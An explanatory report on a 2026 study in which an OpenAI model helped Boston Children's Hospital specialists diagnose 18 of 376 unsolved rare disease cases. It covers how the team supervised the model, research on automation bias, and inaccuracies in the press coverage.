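# The Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI rare disease diagnoses: how they were received and what comes next

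## What did the Boston Children's study do, and what did it find?

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and the AI company OpenAI reported that a general-purpose AI model had helped specialists make 18 diagnoses among 376 rare disease cases that earlier analysis had left unsolved. The model, o3 Deep Research, was a publicly available OpenAI product from 2025. It is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers written requests, and it can search the scientific literature as it works. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *NEJM AI*, a journal of the New England Journal of Medicine group.

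### Rare diseases and genetic testing

In the United States, a disease is usually considered rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people at any given time. Boston Children's Hospital says 30 million Americans have a rare disease. The total is large because there are so many rare diseases. The technology news site TechInformed cites a National Institutes of Health figure of more than 10,000. Many have a genetic cause, often a fault in a single gene.

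Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's rare disease center and co-wrote the study, described the size of the search in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded panel discussion. A person's DNA has roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code, and about 20,000 genes. Researchers have tied 8,000 to 9,000 of those genes to disease. Sequencing reads the letters, and software then lists the variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Most variants are harmless. Beggs said the list for one patient has perhaps 500,000 rows, with 20 to 30 columns of information about each variant, such as how common it is in the general population, which gene it might affect, and how likely it is to do damage.

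An analyst begins by removing the common variants, since a change that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare illness. Several thousand variants remain, sometimes as many as 10,000, in 500 to 1,000 genes. If a laboratory has sequenced both parents as well as the child (a "trio"), the analyst can narrow the list further by looking for *de novo* variants, which the child has and neither parent does, and for genes in which the child inherited one damaged copy from each parent. These findings don't settle a case by themselves. Everyone has some *de novo* variants, and they are usually harmless. Catherine Brownstein, the center's scientific director for gene discovery and a leader of the study, said in the same discussion that she may spend several hours on one variant, checking databases and reading papers about the gene, before ruling it out.

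Laboratories can sequence the whole genome or only the exome, the roughly 1% of it that codes for proteins. High prices used to limit how often either was done. In *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Brownstein recalled that an exome cost close to $4,000 when she started at the hospital in 2011. When she gave the interview, she had just priced one at $160.

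Cheap sequencing has not given every patient a diagnosis. The diagnostic yield is the share of cases that end in a confirmed diagnosis. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) gives a yield of 25 to 58% for exome sequencing, with genome sequencing adding as much as 8% in cases that the exome leaves unsolved. *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)*, a paper about software for finding patients with similar variants, estimates the yield at about 40% of families. *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the study, reports that roughly half of patients remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. The figures vary because yield depends heavily on which patients a clinic tests and what their symptoms are.

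The *OSMP* paper sorts the reasons families go without a diagnosis by what would be needed to help them. Some conditions do not come from a single gene, and current genetic tests are unlikely to explain them. Other conditions do, but the test used cannot detect the relevant change. Exome sequencing, for instance, can miss a complex rearrangement of the chromosome. In some families, the responsible variant is detectable in the data, but nobody has yet connected that gene or variant with a disease. Once someone makes that connection, reanalyzing the existing data could identify the cause without a new test.

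### Why an old negative result can change

Geneticists call this second look reanalysis. They re-examine the patient's stored genetic data using newer knowledge, without sequencing the patient again. *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis* lists what may have changed since the first analysis. Researchers may have linked a new gene to disease, or found that a known disease causes a wider range of symptoms than they had thought. New evidence may show that a variant is harmful. The patient may also have new symptoms or laboratory findings that suggest a different cause.

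A patient's test results, symptom descriptions and family history also often sit in separate databases with different identifiers and vocabularies. OpenAI notes that even specialists can miss a diagnosis when this information is hard to put together.

Earlier work, done without a language model, had already established that reanalyzing existing sequence data can lead to new diagnoses. In a study of 744 families that included Manton Center cases, genome sequencing led to a diagnosis in 29%, usually after a negative exome. Most of these diagnoses had not required the new sequencing. According to Boston Children's Hospital, reanalyzing the exome data would have been enough to diagnose 18% of the families. In Europe, the Solve-RD project reanalyzed data from 6,004 families and helped diagnose more than 500 patients, according to *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological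 diseases*. Brownstein and colleagues discussed six families with long histories of negative tests in weekly case conferences for a year and reached a reportable diagnosis in three. They used several newer laboratory methods, but part of the gain came from reinterpreting existing sequence data. They note that six families are too few to estimate a rate.

Labor is the main obstacle to reanalysis. A full commercial reanalysis can be slow and expensive, and Jaech and colleagues write that clinics rarely repeat the interpretation as knowledge evolves. Each new paper on a gene may be a reason to reopen old files, and the number of files keeps growing. The Boston study tried using a language model to do the reading while specialists kept responsibility for the judgment.

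### The Manton Center and its work with OpenAI

The files came from the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research ("orphan" means rare), which Boston Children's Hospital founded with the Manton Foundation in 2008. The center is a network of clinicians and scientists from across the hospital. Doctors refer patients to it when they suspect a genetic cause they cannot find, and patients can also refer themselves. The center then collects their medical records and earlier genetic results for a team to review. Beggs said about 5,000 families are enrolled, of whom perhaps 2,000 still lack a diagnosis.

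Those 2,000 are the hard cases that remain. Brownstein told The Cognitive Revolution that in her early years at the center, about 80% of sequenced cases ended in a diagnosis. Sequencing was scarce, so clinicians reserved it for patients whose illness looked very likely to be genetic, and the answer was often obvious once they had the data. Now that any clinic can order an exome, local doctors and commercial laboratories solve the easier cases. The center sees families who have already had a negative result, and its diagnosis rate has dropped to about 10%. Both figures are Brownstein's rough recollections, but they give some context for a single-digit yield.

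Brownstein was using OpenAI's models before the study took shape. The company had given her a grant for ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month subscription, and she was giving it feedback on how the models handled genetic cases. On 4 March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 research institutions, with $50 million for research grants, computing and access to its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025). Brownstein received one of the grants, but the $50 million was for the entire consortium and doesn't indicate how much the rare disease project received. She told The Harvard Crimson that month that she had been working with an OpenAI engineer on diagnosis and that they already had potential diagnoses for "a handful of individuals."

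OpenAI had a stake in the outcome because it made the model, helped support the research and employs at least one of the authors, the statistical geneticist Suyash Shringarpure. The US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development also helped fund the research. A later grant for the center's next stage of work comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a separate body.

### How the team set up the study

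The study was retrospective, meaning it looked back at existing cases instead of following new patients. The 376 cases fell into four groups: 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 61 people with neuromuscular disease, 15 children and adolescents with early psychosis, and 200 cases of sudden unexpected death in pediatrics, in which a child had died without explanation. Many of the cases had already been analyzed through several commercial or hospital pipelines and discussed by teams of specialists. Beggs said the team chose such cases because the center had 10 or 15 years' worth of them, and in many instances nobody had found time to go back with newer information.

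For each case, the researchers assembled a packet of data without the patient's identity. It described the patient's phenotype, or observable features and symptoms, mainly in HPO terms, which are standard codes from a catalog called the Human Phenotype Ontology. There are separate codes, for example, for weakness and for foot drop from a weak ankle. Some packets also included a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. The packet also contained a table of genetic variants, from which the team had already removed the unlikely ones. The table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, the quality of the reading in each family member, and its classification in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their medical significance. Most packets had data from both parents.

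The researchers prompted the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence behind it. The output had to connect the patient's features, the pattern of inheritance, the variant and the published literature in an argument that a specialist could check. Beggs said a typical report listed between two and half a dozen candidate variants, and sometimes none of them was right. Each case took about six to ten minutes to run, according to the researchers' figures in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (Anthony, 2026). At least two team members then reviewed each candidate.

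The team first tested the workflow on patients whose diagnosis it already knew, before turning to the unsolved cases. Because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, the researchers ran these cases twice and checked for the correct answer both times. OpenAI reports success in 48 of 51 cases with a variety of rare conditions and in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In another 15 cases, sequenced with a technology that reads longer stretches of DNA, the model named the correct gene every time and both disease-causing copies in 12. The team also used the solved cases to improve its instructions to the model, so the results are encouraging but not a clean measure of accuracy. Shringarpure recalled that the share of correct answers rose to between 80 and 90% as the researchers noticed recurring mistakes and added warnings to the prompt, such as not to trust a variant supported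 by too few readings of the DNA.

Brownstein told Spichak (2026), for *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, that she was skeptical at first. She changed her mind after the model got 19 of 20 solved cases right. When the team examined the remaining case, it found that the patient had two genetic conditions, only one of which the specialists had recognized.

### What counted as a diagnosis, and how many there were

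Jaech and colleagues decided in advance that a suggestion from the model would count as a diagnosis only if it met three conditions. Reviewers had to classify the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP criteria, the professional rules laboratories use to grade variants. A CLIA-certified laboratory, one that meets US federal rules for producing results used in patient care, had to confirm the finding. The clinical team then had to return the result to the family.

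| Cohort | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9 to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8 to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1 to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7 to 40.5% |
| All cases | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9 to 7.5% |

The confidence interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. It is widest for early psychosis, where two diagnoses among 15 patients could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the highest percentage in the table is also the least precise. The intervals account only for chance, not for how patients came to the center, and another hospital's unsolved cases might be easier or harder to diagnose.

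The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of cohorts. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, and only two of those 200 led to a diagnosis. Of the other 176 cases, 16, or 9.1%, did. OpenAI attributes such differences partly to how likely cases in each group are to have a single-gene explanation. A study with the same model and reviewers but fewer sudden deaths could easily have reported a rate twice as high.

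Two of the 18 diagnoses were for children who had died, and their families received the results. Many of the other patients are now adults. OpenAI counts seven of the 18 as rediscoveries, meaning diagnoses that had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the research team's records.

In OpenAI's customer story *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), published three weeks before the study, the hospital credits its AI work with more than 40 diagnoses of previously unresolved rare conditions. Unlike the study, which reported 18 diagnoses, the story does not give the number of cases examined or define a diagnosis.

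### What the findings looked like

Some of the diagnoses were obvious once the model had flagged them. Brownstein described cases in which the patient had a variant already known to be harmful, but nobody had linked the gene to the patient's symptoms when the family first enrolled. By 2025 that link was in the literature. In one neuromuscular case, the team traced a woman's weakness, which had begun when she was nine, to a variant in the gene *HSPB8*. She has a type of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up inside muscle fibers and weakens the muscles. A genetic counselor called her with the result about a week before her 28th birthday.

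A case from the early psychosis group required more inference. The patient was missing a piece of chromosome 22, a deletion that causes DiGeorge syndrome. The variant table did not list the deletion, so software that only ranks the variants in a table could not have proposed it. But the table did contain a run of low-quality readings on that chromosome. The model linked these to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems and proposed the deletion as the explanation. Whole-genome sequencing then confirmed the deletion.

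The researchers asked the model for a single responsible gene, but in a few cases it proposed two. Variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped explain one patient's muscle and neurodevelopmental symptoms. Another patient had a disorder that arises from the combination of variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3*.

Besides the 18 diagnoses, the team collected hypotheses for further research. Brownstein has talked most about one involving a patient with vitiligo (a loss of skin pigment), a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs, which is one of the center's oldest cases. The model proposed *S1PR1*, a gene for a cell-surface receptor that, in this patient, lacked a stretch of 11 amino acids. Brownstein didn't believe it at first, but the model's search had found a paper from around 2000 that suggested a role for the gene in vitiligo. The paper was so far down the search results that a person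 would probably have stopped looking before reaching it. The team is now investigating the link with the scientist who first cloned the gene. The link remains a conjecture until laboratory work supports it, and Jaech and colleagues list it as a candidate.

### A result about a 2025 model

The team ran its cases in 2025 with o3, which OpenAI had released that April and which was then the most powerful system available, according to *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC News report. The study did not test the newer models that have since superseded o3, or GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI designed for work in the life sciences. The 4.8% yield therefore does not measure what the models of late 2026 can do with such cases.

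It is also hard to say how much of the result is due to o3 in particular. An audience member at the OpenAI discussion asked whether the gain came from the model's reasoning or from giving it the right data. Shringarpure could not remember whether the team had tested any other model, but said that preparing the data had taken a lot of effort and had definitely mattered. Running a current model on the 358 cases that remain unsolved would not answer the question unless the researchers also reran o3, because both models would now have more than a year of new genetics papers to search.

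## How did doctors supervise the AI?

Before each run, specialists decided what information the model would get and what form its answer had to take. Afterwards they judged its candidates, arranged further tests and returned the results. Brownstein told Anthony that "a human has to review everything that the AI does." OpenAI describes the model as a reasoning layer on top of existing genetic software. It stresses that the model did not diagnose anyone, and credits the diagnoses to physicians and other qualified clinical experts. Some of the specialists were not physicians, including Brownstein and Beggs, who are research scientists with PhDs.

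### From the family's file to the model

A case begins with a medical record and whatever genetic results the family already has. Brownstein told The Cognitive Revolution that more and more patients bring their genome on a thumb drive. The study's de-identified packet included basic facts such as age and gender, and OpenAI says no protected health information left approved systems.

The choice of HPO terms matters because a single unusual feature can point to very few genes. Brownstein gave the example of alacrima, a lack of tears, which she called an important clue because it is linked to one particular condition. If nobody codes such a feature, neither the model nor anyone checking its answer against the same packet will see it. A clinician's notes could supply the missing feature, but only some packets included them.

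The variant table was cut much more heavily. Based on the figures Beggs gave in the recorded panel discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (OpenAI, 2026), at least 98% of the table's roughly 500,000 rows are removed before the AI starts picking its two to six candidates.

*aiDIVA*, a paper about a diagnostic system that combines language models with older machine-learning methods, warns that putting every protein-coding variant into a prompt often makes the answers worse, because irrelevant material obscures the useful information. When the system's developers used other software to pick out plausible variants first, the combined system ranked the true cause among its top three in 93.3% of solved cases collected after they had trained it.

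If filtering removes a variant from the table, neither the model nor the reviewers can easily recover it. OpenAI says the study did not systematically examine several kinds of genetic change, including structural variants (large deletions, duplications and rearrangements), repeat expansions (short sequences that repeat too many times), changes deep inside the non-coding parts of genes, and mosaicism, in which only some of the patient's cells carry the change.

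Shringarpure said the team began designing the prompt by asking Beggs and Brownstein what problem to give the model, what output they wanted and which pitfalls it should avoid. They needed more than a ranked list of genes, because a reviewer given only a ranking has to repeat much of the search to find out why a gene came first.

OpenAI warns that language models can misread context or produce plausible explanations that fail on closer inspection. Brownstein had milder versions of these problems with earlier OpenAI models in early 2025. She could not get citations to work properly. Sometimes she asked whether a gene was related to a symptom and got a study about a related gene instead, which she found impressive but too far from her question. In one project on bladder pain, she had the model give quick yes-or-no answers about long lists of genes, and she checked both the yes and the no answers.

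According to OpenAI's description of the Boston workflow, at least two people reviewed each candidate that the model put forward. The description includes no step for rechecking the thousands of variants the model had passed over.

### Practice on solved cases

The trials on solved cases, with success rates of 94% for the mixed cases and 79% for the neuromuscular ones, gave the reviewers some idea of how far to trust these reports. Requiring two correct runs was a sensible precaution because it made a good score by luck less likely, although a second run doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* describes an experiment with GPT-4, a much older model. Researchers gave it 72 scientific articles and asked whether each contained evidence about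 a genetic variant and, if so, whether the evidence suggested that the variant was harmful. Repeated runs on the same articles gave different results, and performance also drifted over time.

In three of the 15 cases with long-read sequencing, the model named the right gene but did not find both disease-causing alleles. An allele is a version of a gene, and a person normally inherits one from each parent. In a recessive disease, both must be faulty. A report that identifies only one faulty allele would describe a healthy carrier, so a specialist would still have had to find the second to complete the explanation.

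Human analysts also make some of the errors that the team's prompt warned against, Shringarpure said. For example, a variant that appears in only a few readings of the DNA may be a machine error.

The success rates may overstate the model's performance, partly because the team refined the prompt on the same cases. Each solved case also had a known answer. In most of the unsolved cases the workflow never reached an answer, yet the model still usually offered several candidates. Success on the solved cases is little guide to how convincing the model's wrong answers look when there is no right answer to find, and reviewers most need to catch those wrong answers.

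The model also scored its own confidence. In the solved cases, the average score was 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. (OpenAI calls these mean minimum scores, so they presumably use the lower score from each case's two runs.) The gap is large enough to be useful, but the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 can't be read as an 85% chance of being right. The averages also don't show how many wrong answers received high scores. The team used the scores to direct reviewers to the most promising candidates, not as evidence for a diagnosis.

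In the early set of 20 solved cases, the model's one apparent error was a correct diagnosis of a second genetic condition that the specialists had missed. Spichak therefore gives the final tally as 20 out of 20.

Brownstein explained that a second cause can escape notice because an analyst finds one convincing variant and stops looking. If some symptoms don't quite fit, the analyst can easily assume that the disease has a wider range of symptoms than anyone had realized. Changing an answer key after seeing the model's answer would normally be suspect, but here the specialists could examine the second variant for themselves in the patient's data.

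### From a candidate to a result

Reviewers graded the candidate variants under the ACMG/AMP criteria, which have five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Only the first two could lead to a diagnosis in the study. To classify a variant, a reviewer weighs evidence including how common it is, how it affects the protein, whether it is new in the child or shared by relatives who have the disease, and how closely the patient's symptoms match those of other people with a fault in the same gene.

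Brownstein described how a promising candidate can fail at this stage. An analyst finds a rare variant in a gene she has never seen. The affected part of the gene is nearly the same in zebrafish and worms, which suggests that it does something important. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, indicates that the variant badly distorts the protein. Then she learns that the variant is common in the patient's ethnic group, which laboratories have rarely sequenced, so it is probably harmless. A newcomer may also get excited about a variant in a gene that varies in nearly everyone, but an experienced analyst will know that such variants are never the cause.

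When the two reviewers disagreed, the team decided by consensus. Including people with different training in that discussion may help. Brownstein recalled an international competition around 2014 in which 23 teams tried to explain undiagnosed conditions in three families. Teams that combined clinicians, genetic counselors and researchers did better than teams of only computing specialists.

A candidate that passed review was still only a research finding. Brownstein told The Cognitive Revolution that confirming it in a CLIA-certified laboratory requires a new sample from the patient. Retesting protects against errors in the original sequencing and sample mix-ups. It establishes that the patient has the variant, but the claim that the variant caused the illness still depends largely on interpretation.

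A genetic counselor or physician then gives the family the result. This can be hard to arrange. Brownstein said some physicians refuse to take part because they don't see what the answer would change, and that for this reason she had been unable to get a finding confirmed for one of her relatives. A correct answer held up at this step would not be among the study's 18 diagnoses.

### A deletion that was not in the table

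The child with DiGeorge syndrome in the early psychosis group went through this process in an unusual way. The child is missing a piece of one of the two copies of chromosome 22. Geneticists call this a 22q11.2 deletion because the missing piece is on the chromosome's long arm (q), at band 11.2.

A deletion that a variant table does not list can still leave traces in the surrounding rows. Sequencing software is designed for two copies of most positions. If one is missing, the machine collects roughly half as many readings there, and the software assigns lower confidence to its results. An analyst could easily have ignored the run of low-quality readings in this child's table, because a poor sample or a hard-to-read stretch of DNA can produce the same pattern. The team had even told the model to be careful with weakly supported variants.

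Together, the poor readings and the child's symptoms suggested a specific hypothesis that specialists could test. Neither would have been enough alone, because many things can lower the quality of a reading and each of the child's problems has many possible causes.

Jaech and colleagues report that whole-genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. This test looked for the missing DNA directly, so the reviewers did not have to rely on how persuasive the model's argument was. The catch is impressive, but a single case doesn't show how many other deletions the model missed, or how often it might mistake ordinary bad data for a deletion.

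### Would the reviewers notice a wrong answer?

For many other candidates, the final judgment depends more on interpretation, and the reviewers made it after reading the model's argument. This leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from experience that an AI was wrong.

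The researchers recruited doctors through an online survey platform. In the first experiment, 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, imagined that they were treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

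The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians could have discovered this by comparing the outcomes. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates. A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they received it or not.

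| | Experiment 1: drug works equally well in both groups | Experiment 2: drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

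In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug much more often to patients the AI had labeled as sensitive, and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first, neither a physician's general attitude to AI nor a belief that this particular system was reliable significantly affected how often the physician gave the drug.

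Physicians who trusted the labels gave the drug to fewer "low sensitivity" patients, so they had fewer chances to see it work in them, which may help explain the result. Physicians who treated more of these patients tended to rate the drug higher for that group (the correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second), but this doesn't establish which caused the other.

The AI may not be the only cause. The experiments had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human expert, and none that received no labels. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. People may find it hard to disregard a label once they have it. Believing that a useless drug works is also a well-known error when most patients recover anyway, and people make it even without a computer's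 advice.

The physicians also had no patient histories, and the researchers had invented the disease so that nobody could draw on existing knowledge. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so many may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might be more willing to question the labels, and they advise caution in applying the results to real clinical practice.

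A study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere is more encouraging. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts in the study tended to trust a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognize the mistakes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Spanish experiments, because expertise can help a doctor recognize bad advice about a familiar disease but helps much less when the disease is imaginary.

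Rare disease specialists know only some of the relevant genes well. Beggs said he knows a lot about a small set of genes and Brownstein knows a different set, but neither knows all of the roughly 8,000 that researchers have tied to disease. For an unfamiliar gene, a reviewer may have to start with the papers the model chose. Vinas told Spichak that people find it especially hard to learn from poor evidence when uncertainty is high, as it often is with rare diseases, so an AI's errors may be harder to spot there.

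The Boston reviewers had advantages over the physicians in the experiments. They knew they were testing an experimental system, could read the patient's information and the cited papers, and had formal criteria to apply. They also didn't accept everything the model suggested. Its reports usually contained several candidates, but 358 of the 376 cases ended without a diagnosis. Some of the diagnoses they accepted also have support from outside the project. Other teams had already reached the seven rediscovered diagnoses, and in several cases public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

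These checks mostly protect families from a false diagnosis, since a wrong candidate that gets past the reviewers may still fail in the laboratory. They are less useful for catching a correct diagnosis that the reviewers dismissed, because rejected candidates are not tested further. The reviewers could also see the model's confidence scores, which may have affected how hard they looked. If they spent less time on candidates with low scores, they would have been less likely to notice any that were correct.

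The study cannot show whether this happened, because it had no group of reviewers who worked without the scores and did not measure how much effort reviewers put into each case. Vinas and colleagues mention a possible safeguard in which clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. In Boston, hiding the score from one of the two reviewers would have been a simple way to test whether it influenced the other.

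## How did the press report the diagnoses, and how accurately?

NBC News reported the study on Thursday 18 June 2026, the day it appeared. Technology sites followed on Friday, and by Saturday ABC News and the British newspaper The Independent had covered it too. Nearly all the coverage was favorable. Most outlets led with the 18 diagnoses, and many also mentioned the 376 cases they came from, though seldom in a headline. General news reports mostly left out the seven rediscoveries and, apart from ABC's, the study's limits.

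### One article on many radio sites

Many people probably got NBC's story secondhand. On the same day, the American radio network iHeartRadio published an article that links to NBC's report in its first sentence. Radio Big Boy's *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026) is one copy. WRKO in Boston and KOGO in San Diego ran it under the same headline, so these stories are copies of one summary rather than independent reports from several newsrooms.

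The summary is fairly good. It includes the 376 cases, a breakdown of the 18 diagnoses by group, the yield of almost five percent, and an outside professor's warning that doctors must still review the results. The stock photo and section labels are odder. The photo shows doctors in virtual reality glasses examining brain tests, which was not part of the study, and the Boston and San Diego stations filed the article under both national news and weird news.

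The text contains small errors. It describes all 376 cases as children with undiagnosed rare diseases, but more than half were sudden deaths, for which a rare disease was only one possible explanation. It also calls the psychosis group "early childhood psychosis," though it included adolescents.

The radio article attributes the phrase "total game changer" to Catherine Brownstein, a leader of the study. She conceded that a yield of almost five percent may seem small, but said that experts had already gone through many of these cases thoroughly. People used the phrase in its headline without the concession, according to the news tracker PULSE, and so did The Independent, whose summary mentions "a result described as" a game changer without saying who described it that way. WRKO's copy links the phrase to the paper in *NEJM AI*, as if it came from there. The paper's abstract is more restrained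 and concludes that the method produced "clinically relevant gains in diagnostic yield."

### Eighteen out of how many?

Anthony, writing for ABC News, made the most serious error. Anthony wrote in the second paragraph that the researchers took "the existing genetic data of 18 pediatric patients" and ran it through the model. They ran 376 cases, and 358 ended without a diagnosis. Anyone who takes the sentence literally will conclude that the model solved every case it was given. The article never gives the larger number and only hints at it near the end, by mentioning that the number of new diagnoses was small.

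Another ABC text was much shorter but more accurate. *Researchers utilize AI to help diagnose 18 children*, which the West Virginia television station WOAY credits to ABC News, correctly reports that the researchers found diagnoses in about one in 20 of the unsolved cases they reanalyzed, though it gives the total only as "hundreds."

The missing total also caused an argument on HIFA (Healthcare Information For All), an online health forum with 20,000 members. On 23 June its coordinator, Neil Pakenham-Walsh, shared The Independent's article with an approving comment about AI in health care. Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, a member in Jordan, asked for the full citation. The article had no link to the study, so Pakenham-Walsh searched the journal's site for the paper and posted the abstract. He now thought The Independent had "hyped" the work by not telling readers about the 376 cases, and wrote that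 "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18."

The complaint about the link was justified, since readers had to search for the paper to check anything. The complaint about the number is weaker, because the Independent's short version of the story, *AI solves 18 medical mysteries in ‘total game changer’ for patients* (2026), does give the figure of 376. But it misstates the result, crediting the model with "nearly five per cent of new diagnoses." The model contributed to all 18 new diagnoses, which made up nearly five percent of the 376 cases.

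Even so, the exchange shows how much the total matters. Pakenham-Walsh was a self-described strong supporter of AI, yet a single abstract changed the tone of the discussion within a day.

Shringarpure, a co-author of the study, was blunter than most reporters, saying in OpenAI's panel discussion, posted on 1 August, that the team had solved 5% of the cases and that 95% remained unsolved. On the same panel, Catherine Brownstein said she felt the reception had been positive and asked how anyone could be upset with diagnosing kids.

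### Who made the diagnoses, and with what?

NBC's headline said that AI "helped diagnose" 18 children, but other outlets sometimes dropped "helped." PULSE's page about the NBC story reproduced the headline, then said in the line below that an AI model had "successfully diagnosed" the children. The Independent's short version said that AI had solved the mysteries. Both descriptions contradict OpenAI, which credited the diagnoses to the specialists even though it had a commercial reason to claim them for its model.

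ABC included the specialists in its story but wrongly described the model as "newly developed." OpenAI had released o3 about 14 months before the article, and The Independent gave the date correctly. ABC's description, along with its references to "its model" and "their models," suggests that the researchers had built their own medical system. The Boston team developed the prompt, the review process and the method of preparing the data, but not the model.

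Feedbagel, an aggregator that cites ABC, repeated the error. It reported that "a new artificial intelligence model developed by OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital" had successfully diagnosed 18 patients, and said the hospital had published the study. ABC had named the journal as the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of *NEJM AI*, which is much less well known.

*AI tools help diagnose 18 children with previously undiagnosed rare diseases*, a story by Sacks that appears to have run in the New York Post, opens with questionable health advice from chatbots, some of which has sent people to the emergency room. It contrasts this with AI "in the right hands." Readers at least had a warning that the Boston result was no reason to trust a chatbot with their symptoms.

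Many headlines said the illnesses had "stumped doctors", which is wrong for the seven rediscoveries, because other teams had already solved them. As far as the researchers knew, only the other 11 were still unsolved. The seven are still a reasonable test of the method, but they are poor examples of AI succeeding where doctors had failed.

The abstract lists rediscoveries as a secondary output and does not explain that they are among the 18 diagnoses, so reporters who worked from it had some excuse for missing this. OpenAI states it plainly in its own account. TechInformed, one of the few outlets to mention the rediscoveries, wrote that the study "also identified" seven of them, which readers could easily take to mean seven in addition to the 18.

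The word "children" also needs a qualification. Two of the 18 had died before the study reached their cases, so in their cases the headline on The Independent's longer article, "AI gave them answers," can only be true of their families. ABC noted that many of the others had grown up while they waited. The patient the press covered most often was in her late twenties.

### How old was Kyra Benton?

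That patient is Kyra Benton, the woman with myofibrillar myopathy. The iHeartRadio article quotes her as saying that the call with her diagnosis came "about a week before my 20th birthday." The quotation probably comes from NBC's report. OpenAI says the call came a week before her 28th birthday, and ABC, which interviewed her, gave her age as 28 in June 2026.

The rest of her history supports the higher age. According to OpenAI, her mother first noticed a problem in karate class when Kyra was nine, and the search for a cause lasted nearly 20 years. That fits a 28th birthday, because a search from age nine to 20 would have lasted only 11 years. The radio article says she searched for "more than a decade," so its writer may have calculated from the wrong birthday. A misheard "28th" would explain the error, though that is a guess. The mistake made her a teenager at the time of the call, which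 matched a headline about children.

In its report on her case, ABC cited a charity called CureMFM13 as saying that only 60 cases of myofibrillar myopathy have ever been published. That figure probably covers only one type of the disease. Myofibrillar myopathy is a group of disorders, as ABC also explained, and the charity's name suggests that it deals with one numbered type.

### Where "more than 40" came from

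The radio article also mentioned that the hospital's use of AI had led to more than 40 rare disease diagnoses. TechBriefly (2026) and Çelebi (2026), in *Harvard and Boston Children's use AI to revisit unsolved genetic cases* on the technology site Dataconomy, reported the same figure. The three articles did not confuse the two totals outright, but they did not explain how the 40 related to the 18.

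The figure of 40 comes from OpenAI's customer story of 29 May, a promotional page that ends by inviting other businesses to sign up. The page first describes the 40 as rare conditions that the hospital has diagnosed, and later as diagnoses "previously thought impossible." The number of conditions and the number of diagnoses could differ, because two patients can have the same condition. The page credits the diagnoses to a "co-pilot geneticist" that the hospital developed, and does not mention o3 Deep Research or the study's rule that a certified laboratory must confirm each finding.

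The 40 diagnoses may well include the study's 18, since the team had called Kyra Benton with her result the summer before. If they include all 18, the hospital made more than 22 other diagnoses outside the study, by a standard it has not described. Adding the two figures would therefore be a mistake, as would dividing 40 by 376, which gives a yield of nearly 11%, more than twice the study's actual yield.

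TechBriefly and Çelebi both attributed the figure to a hospital announcement. The radio article more accurately attributed it to OpenAI, which was promoting its own product.

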